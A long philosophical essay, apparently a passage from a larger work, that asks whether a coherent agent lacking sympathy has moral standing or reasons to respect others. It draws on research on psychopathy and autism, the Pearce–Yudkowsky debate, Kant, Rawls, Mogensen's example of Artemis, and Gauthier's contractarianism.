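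Later reviews give further reasons for caution. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the results of many studies in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* and found that people with higher psychopathy scores made only slightly different moral judgements. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths (2017) complain that philosophers have relied on a narrow selection of the research and ignored findings that don't suit their arguments.

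Nichols isn't the only one who loses something if psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. Some of his opponents have used the same evidence. Wonderly explains that many philosophers believe that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least slightly motivated not to do it. A psychopath who knows that assault is wrong and doesn't care would be a counterexample. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that psychopaths don't make real moral judgements, and they cite the trouble psychopaths have with Turiel's test as part of their case. (Adina Roskies offers a different counterexample, people with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes. She says that they still make normal moral judgements but no longer feel inclined to act on them.)

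Smith has a more cautious version of the view. He holds that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is either motivated not to do it or practically irrational. A psychopath who sincerely thinks he shouldn't rob people, but feels no reluctance to do so, would be irrational because he isn't moved by his own judgement. But the extraterrestrial has never judged that it ought to spare us, so it can't be irrational in that way.

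### Whether psychopaths reason badly

Nichols also assumes that psychopaths reason well, which Heidi Maibom and Kennett both deny. Hare describes a psychopath who was on his way to a party when he decided to buy some beer and realised he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. This was stupid as well as terrible, because he risked years in prison to avoid a short walk.

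Maibom thinks such behaviour is typical. Psychopaths are impulsive, overestimate their own abilities, and find it hard to change course when things go badly. She argues that these faults make them worse at taking the means to their ends and at fitting their intentions to the likely consequences. The faults also make it harder for them to apply Kant's test of whether you could want everyone to act on your principle. To see why it is wrong to make promises you won't keep, for example, you have to think through what would happen if everyone did it, and someone who rarely thinks ahead may not do that.

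Maibom also questions the contrast between emotion and reason. Suppose psychopaths don't learn to avoid hurting people because punishment doesn't frighten them. Their lack of fear is an emotional deficit, but we also expect a rational agent to learn from bad results. So the emotional deficit could make them less rational.

Kennett thinks psychopaths are rational only in the short term, if at all. A psychopath may plan in the morning to become a professional athlete and decide by the evening to be a doctor, with no training for either and no plan to get any. Kennett holds that a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire gives it a reason to act, and then control itself accordingly. Children usually begin to develop these abilities at about the same time as the ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones. She and Steve Matthews conclude that rational agents without morality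 probably don't exist.

Some philosophers would not call all of these faults irrational. As Wonderly notes, someone who never reflects on his desires may still be able to, and if rationality is only coherence, a person who changes his mind twice a day can still be rational. But the man who robbed the petrol station presumably wanted to stay out of prison, so he was probably irrational even by that standard.

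A more serious problem is that the checklist partly selects people for bad planning. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) mentions that its traits include impulsiveness, irresponsibility, poor control of one's behaviour, a constant need for excitement, crime from an early age and an inability to set realistic goals. A woman who cared about nobody but had none of these six traits would score at most 28 on the other fourteen, which is below the usual threshold. So the finding that psychopaths plan badly is partly a result of how they were selected. A cold, careful person is much more like the extraterrestrial, but she would not have been included in the group studied.

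Bad planning is also unlikely to explain indifference to others, since plenty of impulsive people are kind. Four-year-olds plan far worse than adult psychopaths, but most can see that hitting is wrong in a way that wearing pyjamas isn't. Maibom and Kennett give good reason to doubt that psychopaths are fully rational, and so to doubt that Nichols has found a counterexample to rationalism. But they haven't shown that psychopaths would care about others if they planned better.

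### Autism and respect for reasons

Kennett also argues, from a comparison with autism, that psychopaths' lack of empathy can't be why they behave so badly, as many people think it is. She says autistic people lack empathy too, yet many of them are morally conscientious. She thinks the difference is that autistic people have what she calls reverence for reason, a concern to act as reason requires, and psychopaths don't. She draws on Kant, who thought we need a kind of moral feeling to be receptive to reason. A Kantian can therefore accept that feelings matter to morality without basing it on sympathy.

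Bollard objects that the comparison between autistic people and psychopaths uses "empathy" in two different senses. Autistic people often have difficulty with cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else is thinking or feeling. Psychopaths are usually good at this, but they lack an emotional response to what others feel. In another study by Blair and his colleagues, 25 psychopaths did about as well as 25 other people of similar age and intelligence at understanding stories about what other people thought and felt.

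Autistic people generally respond to other people's feelings when they notice them. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough, they reacted and tried to comfort the parent as often as the other children did. In another experiment, autistic adults were worse than other adults at telling from photographs what people were feeling, but once the researchers told them the right answers, their own emotional reactions were much like everyone else's.

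Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old, disappeared on a family trip to a town on the Mexican border. His family spent the day searching and found that he had walked ten miles back to their hotel. It hadn't occurred to him that they would worry. A psychopath in his place might have known that they would worry and gone anyway. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

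Other research counts against the old idea that autistic people lack empathy. *Empathic Brain Responses in Insula Are Modulated by Levels of Alexithymia but Not Autism* (Bird and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans taken while someone near the participant was in pain. People with more alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions, had weaker responses. Many autistic people have alexithymia, but so do some people who aren't autistic. Once the researchers took it into account, they found no difference between autistic people and others. Damian Milton argued in 2012 that misunderstanding goes both ways, since people who aren't autistic often misread autistic people. If so, some of what looked like a deficit in autistic people may be a mutual difficulty in understanding each other.

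This undermines Kennett's argument as she states it. If autistic people usually respond to suffering they recognise, they aren't examples of people who became moral without affective empathy. Bollard thinks this response is crucial to their ability to act from reverence for reason. Part of Kennett's point still holds. A person who can't read faces may learn to ask a friend whether he is upset, and may keep to a rule about asking even when she feels nothing at that moment. She treats him well by thinking about what to do, while other people rely on a glance. But she may have learned the rule because she already cared about him.

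The extraterrestrial could also, it seems, revere reason. Suppose it wants very much to act as reason requires, and gives up any plan as soon as it finds a good argument against it. That would lead it to respect us only if it took our interests to be reasons. Similarly, a judge devoted to the law will enforce whatever laws she believes there are, but she can't learn from her devotion what the laws are. So Kennett can explain the moral difference between two people by their reverence for reason only if reason requires concern for others and a person who reveres reason can find that out. Korsgaard and Smith tried to establish those claims, and observations of psychopaths and autistic people can't establish them for Kant.

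### Whether indifference to pain is ignorance

Perhaps the extraterrestrial reasons perfectly well but doesn't really know what pain is. A rapist in Hare's research said he didn't understand why his victims were frightened. He said that he had been scared himself and that it "wasn't unpleasant". It seems natural to say that he was missing a fact about fear and might have acted differently if he had known it.

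The philosopher David Pearce defended a general version of this idea in an argument on the website LessWrong. The argument started from an example in *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote with a contributor called crazy88. Jane is in a new restaurant and can't decide between a hamburger and monkfish, which is wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if he isn't. She shouldn't go hungry, because ordering the hamburger is better for her whether the chef is good or bad. This illustrates the rule that you shouldn't choose an option if another is better whatever happens.

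Pearce, who is a vegan, objected to using Jane as a model of rationality. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his own comments, he says that she has ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. He thinks she makes the same mistake as someone who drinks too much at a party. The drinker strongly prefers not to have a hangover tomorrow, but he can feel his desire for another drink now, so he acts on the weaker preference. Similarly, Jane can feel her own desire for a burger but can only dimly imagine the cow's terror. Pearce argues that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't act on the weaker preference just because the stronger one was harder to imagine. On his view, we all suffer from the illusion that we are at the centre of the world, and anyone who took the scientific picture of the world seriously would give it up.

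Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, replied that Jane needn't have any false beliefs. She can know exactly how strong the cow's preference is, and that she has no special place in the world, and still choose whatever gets her the most burgers. This seems right to me. The drinker is neglecting a hangover that he himself will care about tomorrow, but Jane will never feel the cow's terror. To say that she should count it anyway, we need a claim about what she has reason to do, and more accurate beliefs about the world won't give us one.

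Pearce also argues that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He says that we can know every physical fact about a bat and still not know what it is like to find your way by echoes. In the same way, you could predict everything a person in agony will do without knowing what agony is like. He thinks that being disturbing is part of what agony is like, so anyone who remains undisturbed hasn't learned what it is like.

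Yudkowsky answers with an imaginary machine that chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It could have a perfect account of human pain, predicting what we would do to avoid it and explaining why we find it so hard to describe, but it would use this knowledge only to make more paperclips. Pearce can say that the machine doesn't really know what pain is, because our pain doesn't move it. But Yudkowsky points out that we could say the same about Pearce. If the machine had feelings, and paperclips seemed overwhelmingly wonderful to it, then Pearce wouldn't know what it was like to be that machine unless he wanted to make paperclips too. Yet nobody thinks our lack of interest in paperclips shows that we have overlooked a fact about their value.

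Pearce thinks the two cases differ. If someone gave a man an obsession with paperclips by putting electrodes in his brain, the paperclips would seem valuable to him only because of their connection to his feelings of pleasure. If a surgeon cut that connection, they would no longer seem so. But agony, Pearce says, is bad in itself for whoever feels it. He doubts that anything could matter to a creature that felt neither pleasure nor pain.

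Pearce may well be right that agony is bad for whoever has it. But like Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, this supports only a reason to avoid one's own agony. Showing that one has a reason to relieve anyone else's takes further argument.

Another participant, shminux, brought up psychopaths, who often understand what their victims feel but aren't moved by it. Pearce conceded that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer, but said that he can't represent another person's experience as if it were literally his own. Pearce's model for this ability is the mirror-touch synaesthete, who feels a touch on her own body when she sees someone else being touched. He thinks that if we all had an extreme form of this condition, nobody could run a slaughterhouse, because harming others would be like harming oneself.

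Understanding someone's pain may mean three different things. You can know that someone is in pain, as when a nurse reads it on a chart. You can know what the pain is like, perhaps because you once had the same injury. And you can be moved by it. You might remember last year's toothache very well, and know just what your neighbour is going through with hers, without being troubled by either. Pearce could reply that a memory is only a faint copy, and that you would fully know what her toothache was like only if it hurt you as much as it hurts her. But by that standard, knowing what a pain is like means being in pain. Anyone who knows it will then be disturbed, but this gives us no reason to think that the undisturbed person is wrong about anything in the world.

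Sharing another person's pain wouldn't give you a reason to help her for her own sake either. If you felt a stabbing pain whenever you saw someone bleeding, you would want the pain to stop. You could stop it by bandaging the wound, but also by shutting your eyes or taking a strong painkiller. A slaughterhouse owner with Pearce's condition could avoid the pain by hiring people without it and working from an office in town. We need sympathy or a recognised duty to explain why someone would go back and help after the painkiller had worked.

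At least one commenter in the exchange seemed to know that other creatures were suffering without caring. The commenter, notsonewuser, described burning ants with a magnifying glass and said that part of the fun was knowing that they were suffering. Pearce answered that anyone who enjoys a creature's panic has misrepresented it, because the creature finds nothing enjoyable about panic. His answer seems to confuse what a feeling is like with how someone else reacts to it. You can laugh when your brother slips on the ice without thinking that he is enjoying himself.

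Pearce's argument works best against agents like the man who didn't find fear unpleasant. They seem to lack knowledge, and the extraterrestrial may too if it has never suffered. But lacking knowledge doesn't make an agent irrational. We don't know what it is like to be a bat, and nobody considers us irrational for that. An agent would be irrational only if it had good reason to find out and didn't try. Whether the extraterrestrial has any reason to find out what we feel depends on whether our feelings matter to it.

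A realist such as Parfit can still say that the extraterrestrial has missed a fact about reasons. But the extraterrestrial could miss such a fact while knowing exactly what our pain is like.

### Agents that were never built to have sympathy

One clear example would be enough to show that a rational agent can lack sympathy, but researchers haven't yet found one among humans. People who meet the usual threshold for psychopathy tend to plan badly as well as care little about others, and autistic people mostly do care. This doesn't show that such an agent is impossible, especially since researchers have studied many prisoners but few careful, law-abiding people who are cold.

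Human psychology also links abilities that could be separate in other creatures. A child who isn't afraid of punishment may have trouble learning both to plan and to be kind, because humans normally use fear in learning both. A creature that learned to plan by calculating the odds might plan very well without ever becoming kind. Kennett and Matthews may be right that the two abilities develop together in children, but that is weak evidence about other species. Children also begin to walk and talk at about the same age, but a creature without legs might still be able to talk.

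In the argument with Pearce, a participant called khafra made the related point that one creature's preferences can affect what another does only if something connects those preferences to the other's planning. In humans, natural selection supplied the connection, because our ancestors did better if they cared about their relatives and companions. A machine designed from scratch, or an animal that evolved alone, might have no such connection. Khafra's point explains how an intelligent being could be indifferent to us, but it leaves open whether that being has a reason to care.

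We should also be careful about calling the extraterrestrial defective. Doctors treat psychopathy as a disorder partly because most people do respond to others' distress. Being unable to smell is a disorder in humans, but not in a species that never had noses. The extraterrestrial may likewise be a healthy member of its species, so we can't conclude that its reasoning has gone wrong just because psychopathy is a disorder in humans. But if everyone has a reason to relieve pain, being healthy doesn't show that the extraterrestrial reasons well, since a whole species could fail to see that reason, just as it could fail to see red.

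Research on autism also suggests that an agent may seem to lack sympathy because it doesn't recognise distress. People who watched autistic children fail to comfort a parent once concluded that the children didn't care, but many of the children hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. According to Bollard, Peter Hobson observed that children who are blind from birth can also seem unresponsive to others, largely because they can't see the signs of what people are feeling. Human distress might be even harder for an extraterrestrial to recognise. If we met one that stood by while a person cried, we would need to find out whether it knew what crying was before deciding that it had no sympathy.

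## Which rational capacity is supposed to give standing

Step 4 of the argument from variation depends on which rational capacity gives humans their standing, since the extraterrestrial may have some of our capacities and lack others. The claim that rational agents have standing covers more or fewer agents depending on which capacity "rational" refers to.

Kant, John Rawls and recent writers on autonomy name different capacities, and Kant's readers disagree about which one he meant.

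### Kant on setting ends and acting from the moral law

Kant says that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means a capacity, not the human species. Reath cites Kant's descriptions of it as the capacity to set oneself any end whatever and as the capacity to carry out all sorts of possible ends. "Any end whatever" includes silly and wicked ends, so a burglar planning a break-in is using his humanity.

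Hamblin-Yule (2023), in *The Gallows Alien*, explains personality, the capacity to act on the moral law, with one of Kant's own stories. A man claims he can never resist his lust, but he would resist if he knew he would be hanged straight afterwards. That takes only a stronger desire, as when a mouse leaves some cheese because a cat is beside it. Then the man's prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thinks he knows that he could. No desire of his would explain a refusal, so his knowledge that he could refuse reveals his personality.

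In a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant says that, as far as we can see, a being could have reason without personality. Even the most rational being might act only when it wanted something, and calculate very carefully how to get as much of it as possible, without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. Kant adds that if we hadn't found the law in ourselves, no amount of clever reasoning would have led us to it.

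The being in Kant's note closely resembles the extraterrestrial. This is surprising because Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being. Hamblin-Yule takes the note to mean that a rational being need not be a person. If so, the moral law may bind only beings whose reason can move them without the help of a desire, and Kant uses "rational" in two senses. But the words "as far as we can see" allow a more modest reading. Kant may be saying only that we can't prove, from the idea of reason alone, that a rational being has personality. It would then be an open question whether the being in the note could exist.

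If the being in the note could exist, Korsgaard and Allen Wood would say it has dignity, the special worth that Kant thinks we must respect. They base dignity on humanity, and the being can set ends as well as anyone. According to *The problem of the Kantian line*, Wood thinks we should respect even fragments of rational nature, such as those in small children who can't yet set ends by reasoning.

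Other passages in Kant point to personality. In the *Groundwork*, he says that humanity has dignity insofar as it is capable of morality. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that the ability to set ends merely makes a human being more useful than other animals, and that we are beyond price only as beings capable of morality. On this reading, the being in the note has no dignity, however clever it is. It also can't do wrong. *The problem of the Kantian line* illustrates this by supposing that only people over eighteen counted as persons. It would then not be wrong for us to use children for target practice, or for them to use us.

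Richard Dean holds that only a good will, a commitment to acting morally, has the worth that Kant describes. The being in the note has no such commitment, but neither do many human beings, and most people think killing a selfish man is just as wrong as killing a kind one. A defender of this reading can say that we should treat everyone as if they had a good will, since we can't know who does. That would protect selfish people, but it wouldn't explain why killing one wrongs him.

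The argument from variation works best if dignity depends on personality. A callous man has the capacity to act morally and ignores it, whereas the extraterrestrial may never have had it. This difference gives the argument's defender a reason to treat them differently, which a simple appeal to sympathy couldn't provide. But the defender must then show that the extraterrestrial lacks personality, and its indifference to us isn't enough, because a callous man is indifferent too.

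Hamblin-Yule imagines a species of small, docile aliens that we plan to use as farm animals. She argues that if even one of them chose to die rather than live as a slave, we would have to accept that the whole species had personality, because no desire could explain the choice. Yet she also discusses Cato, who killed himself after Caesar's victory, and thinks he did it to avoid losing face. A visitor from another planet could easily have mistaken his pride for principle, and we could mistake an alien's hatred of captivity for principle in the same way.

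If there is no reliable test, caution may be sensible. *The problem of the Kantian line* uses the example of a basket of white beads, one of which is a natural pearl. It would be foolish to throw any away before you know which one is the pearl. The paper applies this to children who may or may not have become persons yet, but the advice seems just as good for aliens.

### Regan's doubt about setting ends

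A man might spin a wheel every morning and devote the day to whatever comes up, such as counting lampposts or collecting bus tickets. He sets himself ends and may pursue them very efficiently, but it is hard to see why this ability should give him a special worth.

Donald Regan raised a doubt of this kind in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). If nothing is worth choosing until we choose it, all our choices are as arbitrary as the man's, and a power to make arbitrary choices has no obvious value. The power looks more impressive if some things are good whether or not we choose them, because we can then use it to recognise and pursue them, but then those things don't get their value from our choosing. Regan's own view is closer to this second one. *How to Be a Moorean* (2003) defends G. E. Moore, who thought that goodness was a real property that couldn't be reduced to anything else.

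In *Why am I my brother's keeper?*, Regan applies the doubt to himself. He says he has ordinary self-esteem and is quite selfish enough, and many things in his life have some value. But when he calmly looks for a deep worth in himself that would justify anyone in caring about things for his sake, he can't find it.

A Kantian can reply that, if Korsgaard is right, Regan already values himself whenever he orders soup just because he would like some. Regan could answer that he listens to Mozart because the music is good, not because he himself is important. That seems right about Mozart, but ordering soup is harder to explain this way.

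Even so, the reply shows at most that Regan treats himself as valuable. He may be mistaken, so Kantians need a further argument that rational nature is the source of value. *Rational Nature as the Source of Value* (2011) defends that claim, while accepting that it isn't obvious what "source of value" means.

If Regan is right, the power to set ends doesn't give standing to the extraterrestrial or to us. The first step of the argument from variation would then be false, at least if "rational agents" means beings that can set ends.

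In *The Value of Humanity*, Theunissen offers a way to keep part of the Kantian view. She thinks people, like other valuable things, have value because they can be good for someone. A violin can be good for a musician, and a person can be good for herself because she has final ends, things she pursues for their own sake. The extraterrestrial has final ends too, so it would seem to have value in the same way, provided its life can go well or badly for it.

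### Rawls's two moral powers

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that two capacities, which he called moral powers, make someone a free and equal citizen. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act on them for their own sake. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's life worth living. Rawls counted everyone with enough of both as a full and equal member of society. He meant this as an account of citizenship, not of all moral standing. He thought that animals fall outside justice but that we still owe them compassion.

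In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They are writing about future AI systems and don't believe any existing system has both capacities.

Understanding and applying rules seem to be purely intellectual tasks. Rawls also required acting on them for their own sake, to exclude people who cooperate only while it suits them. Two rival gangs, for example, may keep a truce because neither can win, and break it as soon as one of them gets more guns. Acting on rules for their own sake seems harder than understanding them because it sounds as if it requires sincere feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that the requirement is met by anyone who would keep to fair terms even when they would gain by breaking them. A machine could do that reliably without feeling anything. They add that we can't check other people's motives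 either, and that Kant doubted whether we can be sure even of our own.

Reliably treating people fairly may not be quite enough for a sense of justice. A man terrified of hell might treat everyone fairly whatever the temptation, and we might still doubt that he had a sense of justice. But his case doesn't show that a sense of justice requires sentience, because he has plenty of feeling but lacks the right reason for acting.

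A conception of the good doesn't have to be about feelings. An artist might devote herself to her paintings without caring whether they made her happy, and Rawls would have no grounds for denying that this was her conception of the good. Rawls does mention affection for other people, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an agent without affection could still count other people's flourishing as important in itself when deciding what to do.

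Someone might object that a being without sentience can only imitate understanding. The two philosophers call the supposedly genuine kind "champagne understanding" and the imitation "sparkling understanding", and ask what the genuine kind would add. If machines had kept to fair terms for years and helped produce shared wealth, it would be hard to justify telling them that they could contribute to it but never receive any.

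They also imagine a machine that has both moral powers and then acquires the faint sentience of a shrimp. If sentience were the missing requirement, the machine would go at once from the standing of a chair to that of a citizen. They find this wildly out of proportion. It is odd, but a small addition can make a large difference when it completes something. A torch gives no light without a battery, for example, and that is no reason to think the battery is irrelevant. The point about champagne is stronger because it concerns what sentience would contribute.

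The extraterrestrial has a conception of the good, since it has aims and can revise them. But it considers others only when its own plans are at stake, so at best it would keep a truce with us. Rawls would call it rational but not reasonable. Since he required both capacities, it wouldn't be a full and equal citizen. (Lacking sympathy doesn't by itself mean lacking a sense of justice. A judge might feel nothing for the people in her court and still care very much about treating them fairly.)

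It doesn't follow that we could do what we liked to the extraterrestrial. According to *Artificial Persons*, a sense of justice enables an agent to justify its conduct to others, while a conception of the good makes it appropriate for others to justify their conduct to the agent. The extraterrestrial has plans that we could ruin, so by this reasoning we might owe it a justification even if it never offered us one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't draw that conclusion, because they are asking who can take part in a society based on fair cooperation. But the question of who is owed a justification can have a different answer. If one of your housemates would steal the rent money whenever she could, you have a good reason not to let her look after it, but you should still give her a justification before you throw away her belongings.

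Rawls was uneasy about excluding anyone who lacked the two moral powers. *The problem of the Kantian line* quotes his remark that we obviously have duties to all human beings, however severe their disabilities. He added that if his theory couldn't be extended to guide us in these cases, we might have to reject it. So he didn't think that lacking the moral powers was enough to free us of duties to a human being, and we would need a further reason to treat the extraterrestrial differently.

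### Artemis, who governs herself and feels nothing

Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy, or governing oneself, can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. His example is an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She thinks about what to do and acts on her conclusions. Her judgements about her reasons are coherent and fairly accurate, she is good at finding the facts she needs, and nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, though he doesn't claim that every autonomous agent must be like her.

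This description doesn't imply that Artemis has any affect, and she may never have felt joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. She can't feel sorry for a cyclist who has broken her arm, but she can stop because she sees that the injury is a reason to do so.

Some philosophers would doubt that Artemis could act for a reason at all. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy doing it or think that any good will come of it. His urge explains what he does but doesn't make it sensible. Declan Smithies thinks that to act for a reason, the man would need to be disposed to have feelings of desire, which Artemis can't have. Quinn thinks he would need to believe that turning on radios is good in some way. Mogensen thinks that either would do. That seems right, since people often visit a dull uncle because they think they should, and their visits make sense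 even if they have no desire for his company.

Mogensen also argues that Artemis has no welfare. Hedonists think that our lives go well or badly only because of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and she has neither. Others think that it is good for us to get what we desire, but Mogensen argues that they should count only desires that involve feeling. Even philosophers who think that many different things are good for us mostly list things that involve feeling, such as happiness and loving relationships. He thinks these theories share the idea that nothing can be good for someone who feels nothing about it. Since Artemis feels nothing about anything, he concludes that nothing is good for her.

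Mogensen supports this idea by adapting Dale Dorsey's example of Stan, a successful city lawyer. Stan sincerely believes he would be better off in a small town near his family and friends, but whenever he visits, he is glum and finds it hard to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. Perhaps he is, but the small town makes Stan miserable, which nothing does to Artemis. We can agree that a miserable life is bad for Stan without agreeing that nothing can be good for someone who has no feelings.

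Some philosophers also think knowledge is good for whoever has it. Mogensen replies that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence and no full beliefs, and so perhaps no knowledge. But it would be strange if forming a full belief about something as trivial as the weather could make her life start to go well. He admits he can't rule out every proposed good in this way. A few philosophers even count the kind of self-government Artemis has as a good for her.

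Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would object more strongly. They think we require a person's good to appeal to her because we don't want philosophers to overrule her about her own life. If Artemis says her life is going well because her research is succeeding, it would be paternalistic to tell her nothing can be good for her. Stan's case suggests that people don't have complete authority on this subject. But we correct Stan by pointing to his own gloom, and Artemis has nothing similar.

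### Whether anyone can wrong Artemis

Mogensen thinks we can wrong Artemis even if we can't harm her. His first argument starts from how we treat one another. Suppose your vegan housemate makes a lentil stew, and you secretly add a little meat because you think she needs the protein. You wrong her even if the meat does her good. She may avoid meat for the sake of animals rather than her own welfare, and you may just want her to be strong enough to look after her sick mother. So we seem to have a reason to respect people's choices that is separate from our reason to promote their welfare. If the first reason comes from their autonomy, it should apply to Artemis too.

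The housemate, however, does have a welfare. Her case shows that we should respect some choices that aren't about her own good, but perhaps only because her life can go well or badly. Similarly, a shop's promise to match any price may cover every item but only for customers with a loyalty card. Mogensen would ask why having a welfare should matter here if the wrong doesn't consist in reducing it. That is a fair question, and her case doesn't answer it.

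His second argument uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious creatures who think and have goals much as we do but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry, and Mogensen is inclined to agree.

Mogensen thinks Vulcans' autonomy explains this best. Killing a young, happy person deprives her of much more than killing an old or depressed person does, but it doesn't seem much more wrong. So how wrong it is to kill a person can't depend mainly on how much welfare she loses. Jeff McMahan suggests that it depends on her capacity to direct her own life, which we must respect however good or bad that life is. Vulcans have this capacity too.

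Chalmers thinks that consciousness gives a being moral status. Mogensen replies with an imaginary animal that lives fixed to the sea bed, and whose whole mental life is an experience like hearing a low, muffled tone that never changes. He doubts that this animal matters much more than an unconscious organism. If consciousness adds so little in that case, something else must explain why Vulcans matter about as much as we do.

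Smithies suggests another explanation, which is that Vulcans might matter only because beings who already have moral status value them. Mogensen asks us to imagine a world in which no such being values Vulcans, and he still thinks it would be wrong to kill them. That world is hard to imagine fairly, because we may start to value the Vulcans as soon as we think about them. A bigger problem is that, on Smithies's explanation, someone who killed a Vulcan halfway through a proof it had worked on for years would wrong its admirers, much as someone who smashes a rock wrongs the rock's owner, but most of us would think the Vulcan had the stronger complaint.

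Vulcans are conscious, and the description of Artemis leaves open whether she is. Mogensen suspects that she would have to be. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can often guess correctly what is in front of them, though they have no experience of seeing it. They don't seem justified in believing their guesses. If perception justifies a belief only through conscious experience, it is hard to see how an agent without experience could know enough about the world to govern itself. But Mogensen is tentative about this. He is also uneasy about saying that autonomy matters only in conscious beings, because that looks like prejudice against beings that aren't conscious.

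Even if Artemis has standing, we may owe her less help than we owe one another. Someone who asks you for money to buy food has a claim on you that she wouldn't have if she wanted the money for her church, even if her church mattered more to her than eating. If Artemis has no welfare, all her requests are like the request for the church. We shouldn't kill her or take over her life, but we might not have to pay for her projects.

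### Whether an agent that cares about no one is autonomous

Artemis can't feel sympathy, but Mogensen stipulates that her judgements about reasons are fairly accurate, so if other people's suffering gives her a reason, she will usually recognise it. We therefore can't infer from her standing that an agent who disregards everyone else, such as a coherent Caligula, has standing too.

Whether the extraterrestrial meets Mogensen's conditions depends on which reasons it has. If Street is right, it may have no reason to care about us and may be accurate in thinking so. It could then be as autonomous as Artemis. If other people's suffering gives every agent a reason, the extraterrestrial misses many reasons, and its judgements may not be accurate enough.

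If the extraterrestrial has no reason to care about others, as step 3 of the argument from variation says, it isn't making a mistake, and its claim to be autonomous is stronger. A defender of the argument can't deny it standing for judging its reasons badly, because step 3 implies that it may judge them well.

The extraterrestrial might be autonomous even if step 3 is false. Mogensen says only that his conditions are enough for autonomy, so an agent that fails one of them may still be autonomous. A miser who sees no reason to help anyone can manage his own affairs, and it would be wrong to lock him up and manage them for him.

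### How the candidates apply to four agents

The table compares the candidates. The extraterrestrial is the coherent agent without sympathy. The last agent is an ordinary adult except that she is as cautious about risk as the agents Buchak defends. Even if her caution is a mistake, it is a small one, and she can still set ends, keep promises and run her own life.

Kant could allow that Artemis might act from the moral law without feeling respect for it, since he thought that God, who has no such feeling, always acts as the law requires. So Artemis might have personality even though, as Hamblin-Yule notes, Kant describes respect for the moral law as a feeling.

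| Capacity | Typical adult | Coherent agent without sympathy | Artemis | Adult with an unusual attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting ends (Kant's "humanity") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting from the moral law (Kant's "personality") | Yes | No, if it is like the being in Kant's note | Probably | Yes |
| A good will (Dean's reading of Kant) | Only if she is committed to acting morally | No | Yes, if she is committed to acting morally | Only if she is committed to acting morally |
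| Rawls's two moral powers | Yes | No, because it has a conception of the good but no sense of justice | Yes, if she acts on fair terms for their own sake and neither power requires sentience | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | Probably, and more clearly if it has no reason to care about others | Yes | Yes |

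## Whether an agent with no reason to respect us is still owed respect

Suppose Street is right that the uncaring extraterrestrial has no reason to respect us. To conclude that we owe it no respect either, we also need the reciprocity premise, which is that we owe a being respect only if it has a reason to respect us.

Reciprocity is a much better guide to favours than to serious harm. If your neighbour never returns the tools he borrows, you can stop lending him yours, but it would still be wrong to burn down his shed, however little he would care about yours. The premise sounds fair because a lot of everyday morality works like the lending of tools.

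Infants and animals are obvious counterexamples to the view that we owe respect only to those who have reason to respect us. A week-old baby doesn't act on reasons at all, so it has no reason to respect anyone, but killing it would wrong it. Most people also think we owe it to a dog not to torture it, whatever the dog thinks of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a similar condition that some philosophers accept, on which a being can make moral claims on others only if others can make moral claims on it. The entry points out that this would exclude infants, young children, and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities.

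A defender could apply the premise only to rational agents. The baby can't yet reason, whereas the extraterrestrial reasons well and still finds no reason to respect us. But suppose a head injury left the extraterrestrial with the mind of a dog. We would then seem to owe it more after the injury than before, which is absurd. The defender can avoid this by saying that the premise covers only the special respect we owe to rational agents, and that we always owed the extraterrestrial whatever we owe a dog. This reply is consistent, but the defender must then give up the claim that we owe the extraterrestrial nothing, at least if it can suffer. The reply also doesn't explain why respect for rational agents should have to be mutual.

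### Standing as part of a bargain

Contractarians think moral rules are terms that people would accept because everyone does better under them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. This rough equality gives everybody a reason to make peace. Hobbes added that we can't make covenants with animals, because they don't understand us.

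David Gauthier developed the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two traders leave goods for each other at an agreed place. Each gains 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 4, and the partner gets nothing. Each trader therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose people can often tell who is honest, and honest traders cheat anyone they recognise as a cheat. Then a cheat who fools half of his honest partners averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, while honest traders who recognise one another get 3. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same. This conclusion depends on how well people can judge one another, since a cheat who fooled three-quarters of his honest partners would average 3.25.

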